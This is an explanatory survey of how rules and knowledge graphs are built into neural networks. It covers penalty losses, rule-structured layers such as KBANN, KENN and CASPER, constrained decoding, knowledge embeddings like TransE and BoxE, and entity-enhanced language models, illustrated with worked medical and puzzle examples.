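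A program can also search for inputs on which the rule fails. For each training image, Flinkow and colleagues follow the slope of the penalty uphill to search within a small distance for the altered version that breaks the rule most, then train on that version. This extends the rule to inputs outside the training data, but the search can miss violations. With the fuzzy logics, it found no violation near more than 90% of the test digits, although the proof program showed that violations existed near almost all of them.

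On unlabelled inputs, the loss does not penalise wrong predictions that satisfy the rule. If the network's most probable class for an unlabelled image is wrong, the "exactly one class" rule makes it more confident in that class. If the network predicts the body of a rule, it can satisfy the rule on unlabelled inputs by lowering the body's predicted truth value. This does not raise L_data unless the labelled examples include enough cases in which the body is true.

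## How can a rule be built into the network itself?

Structure constraining builds a rule into the calculation that turns an input into a prediction, so the rule, unlike a penalty, still operates after training. How firmly the rule holds depends on which numbers in the calculation can change during training. KBANN, the loosest method described here, lets almost all of them change. The firmest methods end with a fixed operation that cannot produce an invalid answer.

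### Rules as starting weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a method that turns a set of rules into a complete network before training. KBANN gives each conclusion its own unit and connects that unit to its conditions. The rules must be propositional and cannot loop back on themselves.

Each unit subtracts a threshold from its weighted sum before applying the curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A condition gets the weight ω, and a condition with "not" in front of it gets −ω. For conditions joined by "and", the threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions without "not". Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, a value that worked well in their experiments. A rule with two conditions then has a threshold of 6:

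| Conditions that hold | Sum minus threshold | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| One | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.002 |

A unit for "or" has the same weights but a threshold of ω/2 = 2, so one true condition is enough for an output of 0.88.

When two rules have the same conclusion, KBANN creates one unit for each rule and joins these units with an "or". Suppose a diagnosis follows from a and b together, or from c and d together. If all four conditions fed one unit with equal weights, "a and b" would produce the same sum as "a and c", and no threshold could separate them.

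The program then adds units for inputs that no rule mentions, along with any extra hidden units the designer requests. It links neighbouring levels of the network with new connections that have a weight of zero. Finally, it shifts every weight by a small random amount, because identical units would otherwise develop identically during training.

A larger ω preserves certainty better through a chain of rules, but it also makes wrong rules harder to correct. With ω = 4, if both conditions of a rule are themselves conclusions with an output of 0.88, the next unit returns only 0.74. One more level returns 0.48, about even odds for a conclusion that follows with certainty in logic. With ω = 10, all three levels stay above 0.99, but the curve is about 16 times flatter there than at 0.88, so gradient descent can hardly correct a wrong rule. Towell and Shavlik ran into a version of this problem even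 with ω = 4, because their networks start out with confident answers. They replaced the usual squared error with the cross-entropy, which still gives a large gradient when an output is confidently wrong.

Ordinary training then adjusts the weights and thresholds, and can easily undo a rule. If the threshold of the two-condition unit falls from 6 to 2, the "and" becomes an "or". If one of its weights falls from 4 to 0, the unit stays off even when both conditions hold, because the other weight alone is below the threshold of 6.

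Towell and Shavlik wanted this freedom because they expected the rules to be flawed. In one of their tasks, the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, using rules from the biological literature. Before training, the rules did not recognise any of the 53 promoters in the data, but they did identify relevant positions in the DNA.

A designer who trusts some of the rules can freeze the corresponding units. Towell and Shavlik did so in another DNA task for features that were a matter of definition. They also describe a penalty on weights that move away from their starting values, though they did not use it in their reported experiments. For a weight that starts at v₀ and ends at v, the penalty is proportional to

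(v − v₀)² / (1 + (v − v₀)²)

Moving a weight from 4 to 5 adds a penalty of 0.5, and moving it from 4 to 0 adds 0.94. Because the penalty never exceeds 1, it discourages changes to a rule but cannot preserve the rule when the data strongly contradict it.

### Modules beside the ordinary layers

In KBANN, the rules determine the layout of the whole network. KINS (Knowledge Injection via Network Structuring; Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2022) leaves an existing network as it is and adds one module per rule beside its layers. Each module takes the same inputs as the network and returns the degree to which the body of its rule is true.

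A program builds the module from the rule's parse tree, with one neuron for each operator. "And" becomes the minimum of its inputs and "or" the maximum. "a = b" becomes 1 − |a − b|, and the program clips every result to the range from 0 to 1. The module for a flush in poker has four neurons that compare the first card's suit with each of the others, and a fifth that takes the minimum. With the suits numbered from 1 to 4, the module returns exactly 1 for a flush and 0 for any other hand.

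Comparisons are more delicate because their encoding depends on the units of the inputs. "a is at least b" becomes 1 + a − b, again clipped, so a glucose of 124.5 meets the threshold of 125 to degree 0.5 and a glucose of 124 does not meet it at all. But designers often rescale inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before training. If they divide glucose by 200, the threshold becomes 0.625 and a healthy reading of 80 becomes 0.4, which meets the threshold to degree 0.775. The same formula now barely distinguishes a healthy patient from a diabetic one. Magnini and colleagues present their encoding as one of many possible choices, and rules about measurements clearly need one that takes the units into account.

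The weights inside a module can be fixed or trainable. The weights leading out of it are always trainable, because Magnini and colleagues do not want to assume that a rule holds in every case. Training these weights lets the network learn how much each rule should count. In their test, the task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous pieces out of copied genetic material, and biologists had supplied an imperfect rule for each of two kinds. One rule applied to 323 of the 3,190 sequences and was right about 295 of them. The other was never wrong, but it covered only 31 of the 767 junctions of its kind.

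They also mean that a module can stay unchanged during training and still have little or no influence on the prediction. The module computes only the "if" part of the rule, and the "then" part is just the module's connection to the output. Suppose a patient fully meets the first diabetes guideline, so the module returns 1, while the ordinary layers contribute −3 to the score for "diabetic". With an outgoing weight of 5, the score is 2 and the prediction is 0.88. If training reduces the weight to 0.5, the score falls to −2.5 and the prediction to 0.08, but inspecting the module would not reveal this because the guideline inside it is intact.

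Freezing the outgoing weight at 5 would not solve the problem, because the ordinary layers can learn to contribute −8 instead of −3. Training can cancel whatever the module adds as long as another trainable path leads to the same output.

### Corrections of a learned strength

KENN (Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks) applies the rules after the ordinary network has made its predictions. Daniele and Serafini (2020), in *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge*, write each rule as a clause, which is a list of statements joined by "or". "Type 2 diabetes implies diabetes" becomes "not type 2, or diabetes". An extra final layer then raises the truth of each clause by changing the scores z behind the network's predictions. The score of "not A" is the score of A with the sign reversed. For a clause whose n parts have the scores v₁ to vₙ, the layer adds to part i

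w · e^(vᵢ) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(vₙ))

where w is the weight of the clause.

Suppose the network returns 0.7 for type 2 diabetes and 0.4 for diabetes, which is inconsistent. The scores are 0.85 and −0.41. Negating the first gives the two parts of the clause, "not type 2" and "diabetes", scores of −0.85 and −0.41. "Diabetes" is closer to being true, so it receives 61% of the correction. The other 39% goes to "not type 2", which lowers the prediction for type 2.

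| Clause weight w | Type 2 diabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the predictions still break the rule when w is 0.5. They follow it when w is 1, although the predicted probability of type 2 diabetes remains higher than that of diabetes.

The formula favours the part closest to being true because Daniele and Serafini wanted the smallest change that helps. In Gödel's logic, "or" is the maximum of its parts, so the smallest change that raises it is to raise the largest part. The layer adjusts scores instead of predictions so that predictions always stay between 0 and 1 and confident ones move less. Adding 1 to the score raises a prediction of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises one of 0.95 only to 0.98.

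Clauses can also include inputs. For the first diabetes guideline, the designer gives each condition on glucose and BMI a score of 500 if it holds and −500 otherwise. When a patient meets both conditions, almost all of the correction goes to "diabetic". With w = 2, this raises a prediction of 0.3 to 0.76. When a patient fails one of the conditions, the correction goes to an input instead. The layer discards changes to inputs, so the prediction stays at 0.3.

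Gradient descent learns the clause weight w together with all the other weights. It could not learn the weight λ of a penalty this way, because the total loss is always smallest when λ is zero. A clause weight changes the predictions themselves, so it grows if the corrections bring them closer to the recorded answers. If the data contradict the rule, w can fall to zero, and the layer then leaves every prediction unchanged. Daniele and Serafini regard this as protection against faulty rules, but it also means that training can remove a rule the designer is sure of.

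The layer can also let a network compute functions it otherwise couldn't. A network without hidden layers cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and no penalty can change that, since a penalty only selects among the functions the network can already represent. Adding four clauses in KENN's final layer makes this function possible. But the layer doesn't exclude any functions, so Daniele and Serafini warn that KENN typically does not work well with a base network flexible enough to satisfy the clauses without help, because nothing then favours satisfying them.

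Clauses can also conflict, because the layer adds up their corrections. The clauses "A or B" and "not B, or C" together imply "A or C". But if the first clause pushes B up while the second pushes it down, the pushes partly cancel and neither A nor C changes. Daniele and Serafini call this a collision. They calculate that, if each clause pushes only its highest-valued statement, two clauses with two statements each collide for one in six random predictions, and two clauses with four statements each collide for 0.7%.

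### Outputs that cannot break a hierarchy

A designer can rule out violations altogether by ending the network with an operation that has no trainable weights. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) does this for class hierarchies, using a final layer that gives each class the highest raw score among itself and all its subclasses.

With raw scores of 0.4 for diabetes and 0.7 for type 2 diabetes, the layer returns 0.7 for both. Diabetes can never score lower than type 2 diabetes, so no cut-off can label a patient as having type 2 diabetes but not diabetes. This holds however training changes the raw scores, because the maximum of a set is never smaller than the maximum of part of that set.

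The rule does not determine how to repair the raw scores, since lowering the type 2 score to 0.4 would satisfy it just as well as raising the diabetes score to 0.7. If the patient has no diabetes at all, taking the maximum makes the diabetes prediction wrong as well as the type 2 prediction.

The fixed layer also interferes with training, so the loss has to change too. Consider a patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom "diabetes" is correct and "type 2" is not, and suppose the raw scores are 0.1 for diabetes and 0.3 for type 2. The layer copies the 0.3 to diabetes. An ordinary cross-entropy then registers that diabetes should be higher, and the only raw score through which it can act is the one for type 2. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is

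1/(1 − 0.3) − 1/0.3 ≈ −1.9

so training raises the score for type 2, which is the wrong direction, and leaves the raw score for diabetes alone.

This gets worse in deep hierarchies, because every correct class above the wrong one pushes the wrong one's score up. With ten such classes, training lowers the wrong score only if it is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss so that, for a class that is present, only subclasses that are also present can count towards its score. In the example, the slopes become 1.4 for type 2 and −10 for diabetes, so training lowers the type 2 score and raises the diabetes score. In a small artificial test with nine nested classes, the changed loss raised the average area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) from 0.938 to 0.974.

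Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, extended the layer to rules with several conditions and "not". In one of their examples, an image of the abdomen that shows neither the middle nor the upper abdomen must show the lower abdomen. The layer adds the smallest set of classes that makes the prediction comply. This takes time proportional to the number of rules, provided no class depends on its own absence through a chain of rules. If one does, there may be several smallest sets or none, and finding one can take exponential time.

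A later version, CCN+, accepts any propositional formula, but the designer has to put the outputs in order, and this order determines which prediction the layer corrects. According to *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), CCN+ rewrites each formula so that its conclusion comes later in the order than its conditions, and different orders give different layers. If type 2 comes before diabetes, the rule becomes "if type 2, then diabetes" and the layer corrects diabetes. In the opposite order, it becomes "if not diabetes, then not type 2" and the layer corrects type 2.

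### Keeping only the valid outcomes

Renormalisation offers a less arbitrary repair. For the rule that exactly one of three statements is true, the raw outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 give the valid outcomes a total probability of 0.488, the figure behind the semantic loss. The other 0.512 lies on five invalid outcomes, such as "none is true". A semantic probabilistic layer sets those five to zero and divides the rest by 0.488:

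| Outcome | Raw probability | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first is true | 0.336 | 0.689 |
| Only the second is true | 0.096 | 0.197 |
| Only the third is true | 0.056 | 0.115 |
| Any other | 0.512 | 0 |

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, write this for an input x and an outcome y as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

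Here q is the network's own probability, c is 1 if the outcome satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not, and Z is the sum of q · c over all outcomes. An invalid outcome has zero probability no matter how training changes q. Unlike the maximum over a hierarchy, the layer keeps the relative odds of the valid outcomes.

During training, the layer in effect subtracts the semantic loss, the term that loss constraining adds. If the recorded answer is "only the first", the loss is −ln 0.689 = 0.37 with the layer and −ln 0.336 = 1.09 without it. The difference of 0.72 is the semantic loss. Training therefore doesn't push the underlying network to move probability from invalid outcomes to valid ones, because the layer does that anyway. The network only has to learn how to divide probability among the valid outcomes.

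Computing Z requires the same kind of logical circuit as the semantic loss. Ahmed and colleagues add a second circuit for q, because separate probabilities for each output describe many problems poorly. If two routes across a map are equally good, independent outputs give every section of both routes a middling probability and cannot represent which sections belong to the same route. A mixture of several sets of independent outputs can represent this. The layer multiplies the two circuits, which takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.

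They tested the layer on terrain maps from the computer game *Warcraft II*, where a network had to mark the cheapest path across a 12-by-12 grid:

| Training | Valid paths | Entirely correct paths | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The penalty hardly helped here, while the layer raised the share of correct paths by 23 points. The share of correct cells fell slightly, because a valid path that takes a different route from the recorded one differs from it in many cells. A single missing cell makes a path invalid but barely lowers the figure in the last column.

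### Scaling to larger problems

The circuit for the Warcraft maps reached a size of 10¹⁰, which suggests how quickly these circuits can grow. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids summing over all valid outcomes by fixing the outputs one at a time. At each output, the layer finds the values that are still compatible with the rules and the choices made so far. If the network's most probable value is among them, the layer leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise, it picks the most probable compatible value and shifts just enough probability to rank that value first. With raw probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and a rule that permits only the first value, it returns roughly 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with the first value slightly ahead of the second.

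Fixing outputs in sequence could lead to a dead end, in which no compatible value is left for a later output. CASPER prevents this with a compilation step before training. Starting from the last output and working backwards, a program derives every extra rule that the earlier outputs must satisfy so that the later ones can still comply. Its running time grows in proportion to

(r + n) · k^(w + 1)

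where r is the number of rules, n the number of outputs and k the largest number of values that an output can take. The exponent w, the conflict width, is the largest number of earlier outputs to which any one output is tied, either directly or through later outputs. If each output depends on only a few others, a thousand outputs are manageable. But with yes-or-no outputs and a conflict width of 40, the last factor alone is about 2 trillion.

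Konathala and colleagues compared the layers on Warcraft maps of two sizes, with a limit of five seconds per training example:

| Method | Valid, 12 × 12 | Cheapest, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Cheapest, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
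| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER removed after training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

The semantic probabilistic layer timed out on the grid size that Ahmed and colleagues had handled in 2022, so its failure here is partly due to the time limit and to how Konathala and colleagues wrote the rule. Their rule allows a path to cross itself, and they remove any loops before scoring. The result for large maps is still impressive. A plain network almost never draws a connected path across a 30-by-30 map, but adding CASPER guarantees one. However, only about one in eight of these connected paths is the correct, minimum-cost path.

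The last two rows of the table show that the network did not absorb the rule into its weights. Adding the layer to a finished network works almost as well as training with it, and a network trained with the layer draws paths about as badly after the layer is removed as one that never had it. This is as expected, since nothing in training rewarded the network for learning the rule. Removing the layer after training to save computing time would therefore lose the guarantee and most of the benefit.

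CASPER also scaled to long sums of handwritten digits. The other exact methods, including CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer, timed out at 16 digits, while CASPER handled 1,024, taking about four minutes for each pass through the training data. The guarantee makes the total match the digits the network predicts, but those predictions can be wrong. At 99.5% accuracy per digit, a network predicts all 1,024 correctly only 0.6% of the time.

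CASPER is fast partly because it chooses greedily, which can produce strange answers. Suppose a designer encodes "exactly one of three" as three yes-or-no outputs, whose probabilities of "yes" are 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. CASPER sets the first to "no", because "no" has a probability of 0.55, and then sets the second to "no" as well. The rule now forces the third, the least likely of the three, to be "yes". Renormalising would give the third a 8% chance of being the "yes" and the first a 60% chance. The designer can avoid this problem by using a single output with three values, but in a large problem nobody can check every case.

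Training through the layer has a weakness too. When the layer replaces 0.3 and 0.5 with two values near 0.4, raising one raw value and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the result, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Konathala and colleagues restore the gradient by adding a penalty on the distance between the raw and corrected outputs. Adding a soft constraint during training may therefore help even when the network has a hard one, though the gain here was only about one percentage point.

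### Constrained decoding in language models

A language model produces text by choosing one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Constrained decoding applies a hard rule to these choices by using a program that, before each one, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. If a form accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model gives "yes" 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "maybe" 0.6, the program changes "yes" to 0.75, "no" to 0.25 and "maybe" to 0. The model's weights stay the same, so the rule requires no further training, and further training can't undo it while the program is running.

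Choosing step by step has the same drawback as in CASPER. Suppose a text can begin with A or B, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. After A, only 10% of the model's probability lies on permitted endings, and after B, 90% does. Valid texts that begin with A therefore have a total probability of 6%, and those that begin with B have 36%, so renormalising over valid texts would give A 14%. Removing forbidden tokens one step at a time still gives A 60%, because the forbidden endings only come up after the first choice. The output obeys the format but is often a text to which the model assigns low probability.

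Renormalising over whole texts would require summing over every permitted continuation, and there are usually far too many to do this directly. Konathala and colleagues describe Ctrl-G, a system for controlled text generation, as a recent application of the principle behind semantic probabilistic layers.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to complete Sudoku boards and used the CASPER layer to correct its probabilities for each cell. The layer enforced the ban on repeated digits separately for each row, column and box. With CASPER, the model completed 65% of the boards correctly, compared with about 25% with either of two approximate methods that give no guarantee.

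### The price of a guarantee

Like any injected knowledge, a hard constraint can only refer to what the network receives or predicts. A layer can prevent the network from recommending two drugs that must not be combined, but it cannot account for an allergy that isn't in the data.

If the network predicts a rule's condition as well as its outcome, building in the rule guarantees only that the two predictions agree. The network can therefore satisfy the rule vacuously, by failing to predict the condition. For example, if the rule is to refer every patient with retinopathy, a screening network that misses a patient's retinopathy can send the patient home without breaking the rule.

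A wrong rule does more damage when it is hard. If the splice-junction rule that was right about 295 of 323 sequences were hard, it would force a wrong answer on the other 28, and more training data could not correct them. KBANN and KENN could weaken the same rule during training, and KINS could reduce its influence on the output.

Training data that contradict a built-in rule can make training impossible. Suppose a designer builds the first diabetes guideline into a semantic probabilistic layer, and the training file contains a patient with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 33 whom a doctor recorded as not diabetic. The layer gives that label a probability of zero, so the loss, −ln 0, is infinite. A hard rule can't be traded off against the data as a penalty can, so the designer has to delete the example, change its label or soften the rule.

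When a guideline's conditions are all measurements, as they are here, a hard layer is also just an if-statement. It returns 1 for every patient above both thresholds, whatever the network's estimate. A patient with a BMI of 33 and a glucose of 124 might get a prediction of 0.3, which would jump to 1 if the glucose were 125.

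## How is knowledge turned into vectors that a network can use?

A rule with two conditions is easy to encode as a loss penalty or a network layer. A medical knowledge graph is harder to encode this way, because it can hold millions of facts about drugs and diseases, and hardly any of them directly determine what a network should predict for a given patient. Knowledge embedding instead compresses the graph into vectors that the predictor can take as input.

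### True triples and corrupted ones

In the triple (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes), the subject, metformin, is the head, and the object, type 2 diabetes, is the tail. An embedding method gives a vector to each relation and each entity (anything that can be a head or a tail), and uses a formula to score any triple from its three vectors. The vectors start random, and training adjusts them until true triples score better than false ones.

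A knowledge graph lists only true facts, so the training program has to make up false ones. It replaces the head or the tail of a triple with a random entity, which might give (metformin, treats, pneumonia). Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, used such corrupted triples to train TransE, the best-known embedding method, which dates from 2013. TransE represents a relation as a step through space, so adding the relation's vector r to the head's vector h should lead to the tail's vector t. The distance d between h + r and t measures how badly a triple fits. The loss for a true triple and its corrupted version is

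max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

Here h′ and t′ belong to the corrupted triple, and γ is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the corrupted triple fits worse than the true one by at least γ. TransE also rescales every entity vector to length 1, because otherwise training could lower the loss just by making the vectors longer.

### A drug and a disease in two dimensions

In two dimensions, vectors of length 1 all end on a circle. Suppose training has already placed four entities there:

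| Entity | Vector |
|---|---|
| Metformin | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Type 2 diabetes | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Amoxicillin | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Pneumonia | (0.6, −0.8) |

If the vector for "treats" is still (0.6, −0.8), metformin plus "treats" is (0, 0), which is 1 away from both type 2 diabetes and pneumonia. With γ = 1, the loss is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Gradient descent moves "treats" straight up, which brings the sum closer to the true tail and further from the false one. With α = 0.1, one step changes the vector to (0.6, −0.64). The two distances become 0.88 and 1.13, and the loss falls to 0.75.

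When the vector for "treats" is (1.2, 0), adding it to metformin's position gives exactly the position of type 2 diabetes. Pneumonia is 1.6 away from that point, and the loss is zero. The same vector also leads from amoxicillin to pneumonia. If other facts had determined the positions of those two entities, the model would predict that amoxicillin treats pneumonia even if the graph did not contain this fact.

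Researchers developed these methods mainly to fill such gaps. In Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, 71% of people had no recorded place of birth, according to *BoxE* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020). The gaps also affect training, because a corrupted triple may be a true fact that the graph lacks, and training then lowers its score. This seldom happens, because each random replacement is drawn from thousands of entities.

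Two dimensions are too few for a real graph. Only two points on the circle are still on it after a shift of (1.2, 0), so a third drug and its disease could fit exactly only by sharing another pair's vectors. Bordes and colleagues used up to 50 dimensions, and later models use up to 1,000.

### What TransE cannot represent

Some relations hold in both directions. If warfarin interacts with aspirin, then aspirin interacts with warfarin. To fit both triples exactly, the vectors must satisfy

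h + r = t and t + r = h

Adding the two equations gives h + t + 2r = h + t, so r = 0 and therefore h = t. Warfarin and aspirin get the same vector, as does every drug that interacts with either of them. TransE cannot distinguish these drugs in any other relation, so if it predicts that aspirin treats headaches, it predicts that warfarin does too.

Training does not require an exact fit, which softens the problem. With squared distances, the errors of the two triples are

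‖h − t‖² + ‖r‖² + 2r · (h − t)

‖h − t‖² + ‖r‖² − 2r · (h − t)

TransE's distances for (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) are equal only if h − t is perpendicular to r, as *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (2017) points out. For given h and t, the sum of the two distances is smallest when r = 0. Even then, h and t can differ, and TransE still ranks the interaction highly as long as the two drugs are closer to each other than to most other entities.

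How much this limit matters in practice depends on the graph. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, built an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric relation and one that never held in both directions. TransE did poorly on it, especially on the second relation. But on a subset of Freebase with 14,541 entities, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, found that TransE almost matched their own model, which can represent symmetric relations. TransE's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct entity) was 0.333, and RotatE's was 0.338. Both models needed a training method that concentrates on the corrupted triples the model currently scores as most plausible. Without it, both scored about 0.30, so the choice of false triples mattered more on this graph than the formula for the score.

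TransE has a similar problem with one-to-many relations. If paracetamol treats both fever and headache, an exact fit gives fever and headache the same vector. TransE also cannot represent a hierarchy of relations, such as the rule that every drug that cures a disease also treats it. To capture this rule exactly, TransE must give "cures" and "treats" the same vector, which makes every treatment a cure.

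### Complex numbers, rotations and boxes

ComplEx, the model of Trouillon and colleagues, uses complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of i, the square root of −1). The score is the real part of

w₁h₁t̄₁ + w₂h₂t̄₂ + … + wₖhₖt̄ₖ

where w is the relation's vector and the bar over t reverses the sign of the imaginary part. This bar makes the order of head and tail matter. In one dimension, let one entity be 1 and the other 1 + i. If w = 1, the score is 1 in both directions, as a symmetric relation needs. If w = i, it is 1 in one direction and −1 in the other.

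RotatE replaces TransE's vector addition with a rotation of each complex number in the head entity's vector. Rotating 1 by 180 degrees gives −1, and rotating again gives 1, so a relation can hold in both directions between entities with different vectors. However, a rotation still leads from each head to a single point, so RotatE has the same difficulty as TransE with one-to-many relations.

In BoxE, each relation has two boxes, one for heads and one for tails. Each entity has a position and a "bump", which shifts the other entity in the triple. A triple is true if both entities, after being shifted, fall inside the corresponding boxes. Because a box can hold many points, BoxE can represent one drug treating many diseases. A designer can also build in the rule that "cures" implies "treats" by placing the boxes for "cures" inside those for "treats".

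| Pattern | TransE | ComplEx | RotatE | BoxE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric relations | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One-to-many relations | no | yes | no | yes |
| One relation implies another | no | one rule at a time | no | yes |
| Two relations in sequence give a third | one rule at a time | no | one rule at a time | no |

The table, based on the analysis by Abboud and colleagues, shows which patterns each model can represent exactly with some choice of vectors. "One rule at a time" means that the model can capture one such rule, but that capturing several together can force unintended conclusions. None of the four models covers every pattern, and training may not find the right vectors even where they exist. Abboud and colleagues prove that BoxE can fit any graph if its number of dimensions equals the number of entities times the number of relations. For a standard test graph with 14,951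 entities and 1,345 relations, that is about 20 million dimensions.

### Joining the vectors to the input

The simplest way to use an embedding is to append it to the predictor's other inputs. A network that predicts complications of diabetes could receive a patient's glucose, BMI and age, followed by the 50 numbers in the embedding of the patient's medication. Its first layer processes all of these numbers in the same way.

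Most networks need an input of fixed length, but patients take different numbers of drugs. A designer can average the vectors of a patient's drugs, though this makes it harder to tell which drugs the patient takes. The designer must also decide whether the vectors stay fixed while the predictor trains. If they can change, they adapt to the task but may stop reflecting the relationships in the graph. Drugs that no patient in the training file takes keep their original vectors, which may then no longer be comparable with the updated ones.

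Embeddings avoid a problem with true-or-false features, whether people or computers create them. Dash and colleagues note that these features cannot share variables, so someone has to specify every useful combination beforehand. For example, the features "takes a blood thinner" and "takes a drug that interacts with a blood thinner" do not show whether the second drug interacts with the particular blood thinner the patient takes. Covering all the combinations requires very many features, and researchers have usually had to choose among them before training the network.

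### Passing vectors along the graph

A graph neural network takes the graph itself as input. Each of its layers updates a node's vector by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. In a common version, the graph convolutional network, the new vector of node i is

zᵢ′ = σ(Σ W zⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ)), summed over node i itself and its neighbours j

where W is a trainable matrix and dᵢ is the number of links of node i, counting one link to itself.

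Take a small graph that links metformin to type 2 diabetes and type 2 diabetes to retinopathy. To see how information spreads, give each node a single number, 1 for retinopathy and 0 for the others, and leave out W and σ:

| Node | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Retinopathy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Each layer passes information along one link, so information from retinopathy, two links away, reaches metformin only at the second layer. The number of layers therefore limits how far apart two facts can be and still influence each other. The plain version of the network handles all links the same way, so "treats" and "causes" spread information identically unless the designer gives each relation its own matrix.

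TransE learns its vectors from the graph before the predictor uses them. A graph network can instead learn W from the predictor's own loss, so its vectors are trained for the task. It can also use a link added to the graph in its next prediction, without retraining. Dash and colleagues also describe a more indirect use of a graph, in a network that processes health records one event at a time. For each event, the network looks up the surrounding part of a medical graph, with relations such as "causes", and uses it to calculate attention weights for different parts of the record.

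### Entities inside a language model

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each token in a text as a vector. Each of its layers recomputes every vector as a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the text, a process called attention. Several projects in 2019 tried to add the contents of a knowledge graph to this process.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, first trained TransE on about 5 million entities and 24 million facts from Wikidata, the public graph that accompanies Wikipedia. A separate program then matched names in a text to these entities. In ERNIE's upper layers, the vector w of a token meets the vector e of its entity in

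h = σ(W_t w + W_e e + b)

and the layer computes new token and entity vectors from h. For a token without an entity, the term W_e e drops out.

Zhang and colleagues added an exercise to pre-training, the general training that precedes any particular task. They hid 15% of the links between tokens and entities, and the model had to choose the right entity from those in the passage. In another 5% of cases, they substituted a random entity so that the model would learn to cope with the matching program's mistakes.

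Zhang and colleagues tested ERNIE on sentences that each expressed one of 80 relations between two named entities. ERNIE achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.3%, compared with BERT's 84.9%. Because the test set was built on Wikidata facts, they had removed the related facts from the graph so that the model could not look up the answers. On general language tests, ERNIE did about as well as BERT. *Entity-aware Transformers for Entity Search* (2022) reports a similar finding from other work, in which extra information about entities did not help when entities were rare in the data or irrelevant to the task.

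ERNIE represents each of about 5 million entities with 100 numbers. The resulting table of 504 million numbers is more than four times the size of the model, which has 114 million parameters. The ERNIE paper describes the knowledge component as small because the model has only slightly more parameters than BERT, which has 110 million.

*E-BERT* (2019) describes a method that needs less computation, since it leaves BERT's weights unchanged and requires no further pre-training. It starts from a set of vectors in which words and Wikipedia entities share one space. Using the many words that also have BERT vectors, it learns a mapping from this space to BERT's, then applies the mapping to the entities. BERT receives the converted entity vectors as if they were ordinary tokens. E-BERT outperformed both BERT and ERNIE on a test of factual questions. The experiments also showed that BERT relied heavily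 on the form of names, for example by predicting that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian.

All these results come from models much smaller than today's language models, which have learned far more facts from text. The size of the gains in 2019 is therefore weak evidence of how much entity vectors would add now.

### Facts as text

*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) inserts the facts into the sentence as words. In a sentence about Tim Cook visiting Beijing, a program looks up both names and adds "CEO Apple" after "Cook" and "capital China" after "Beijing". Words and facts then share one vector space, so a mapping like E-BERT's is not needed (*A short Survey*, 2024).

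The added words can distort the sentence, a problem that Liu and colleagues call knowledge noise. To limit it, they keep the position numbers of the original words, so "is" still directly follows "Cook". They also use a table called the visible matrix to control which tokens can attend to each other. The matrix adds minus infinity to the attention score of each forbidden pair, which makes its attention weight zero. "Apple" can influence "Cook" but not "China", and it affects the rest of the sentence only through "Cook".

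K-BERT uses the graph only when training for a particular task and when making predictions. Liu and colleagues left the graph out of pre-training because it would have pulled the vectors of related names too close together. Leaving it out also lets anyone edit a fact in the graph without repeating the pre-training. They report that K-BERT clearly outperformed BERT on Chinese texts about finance, law and medicine.

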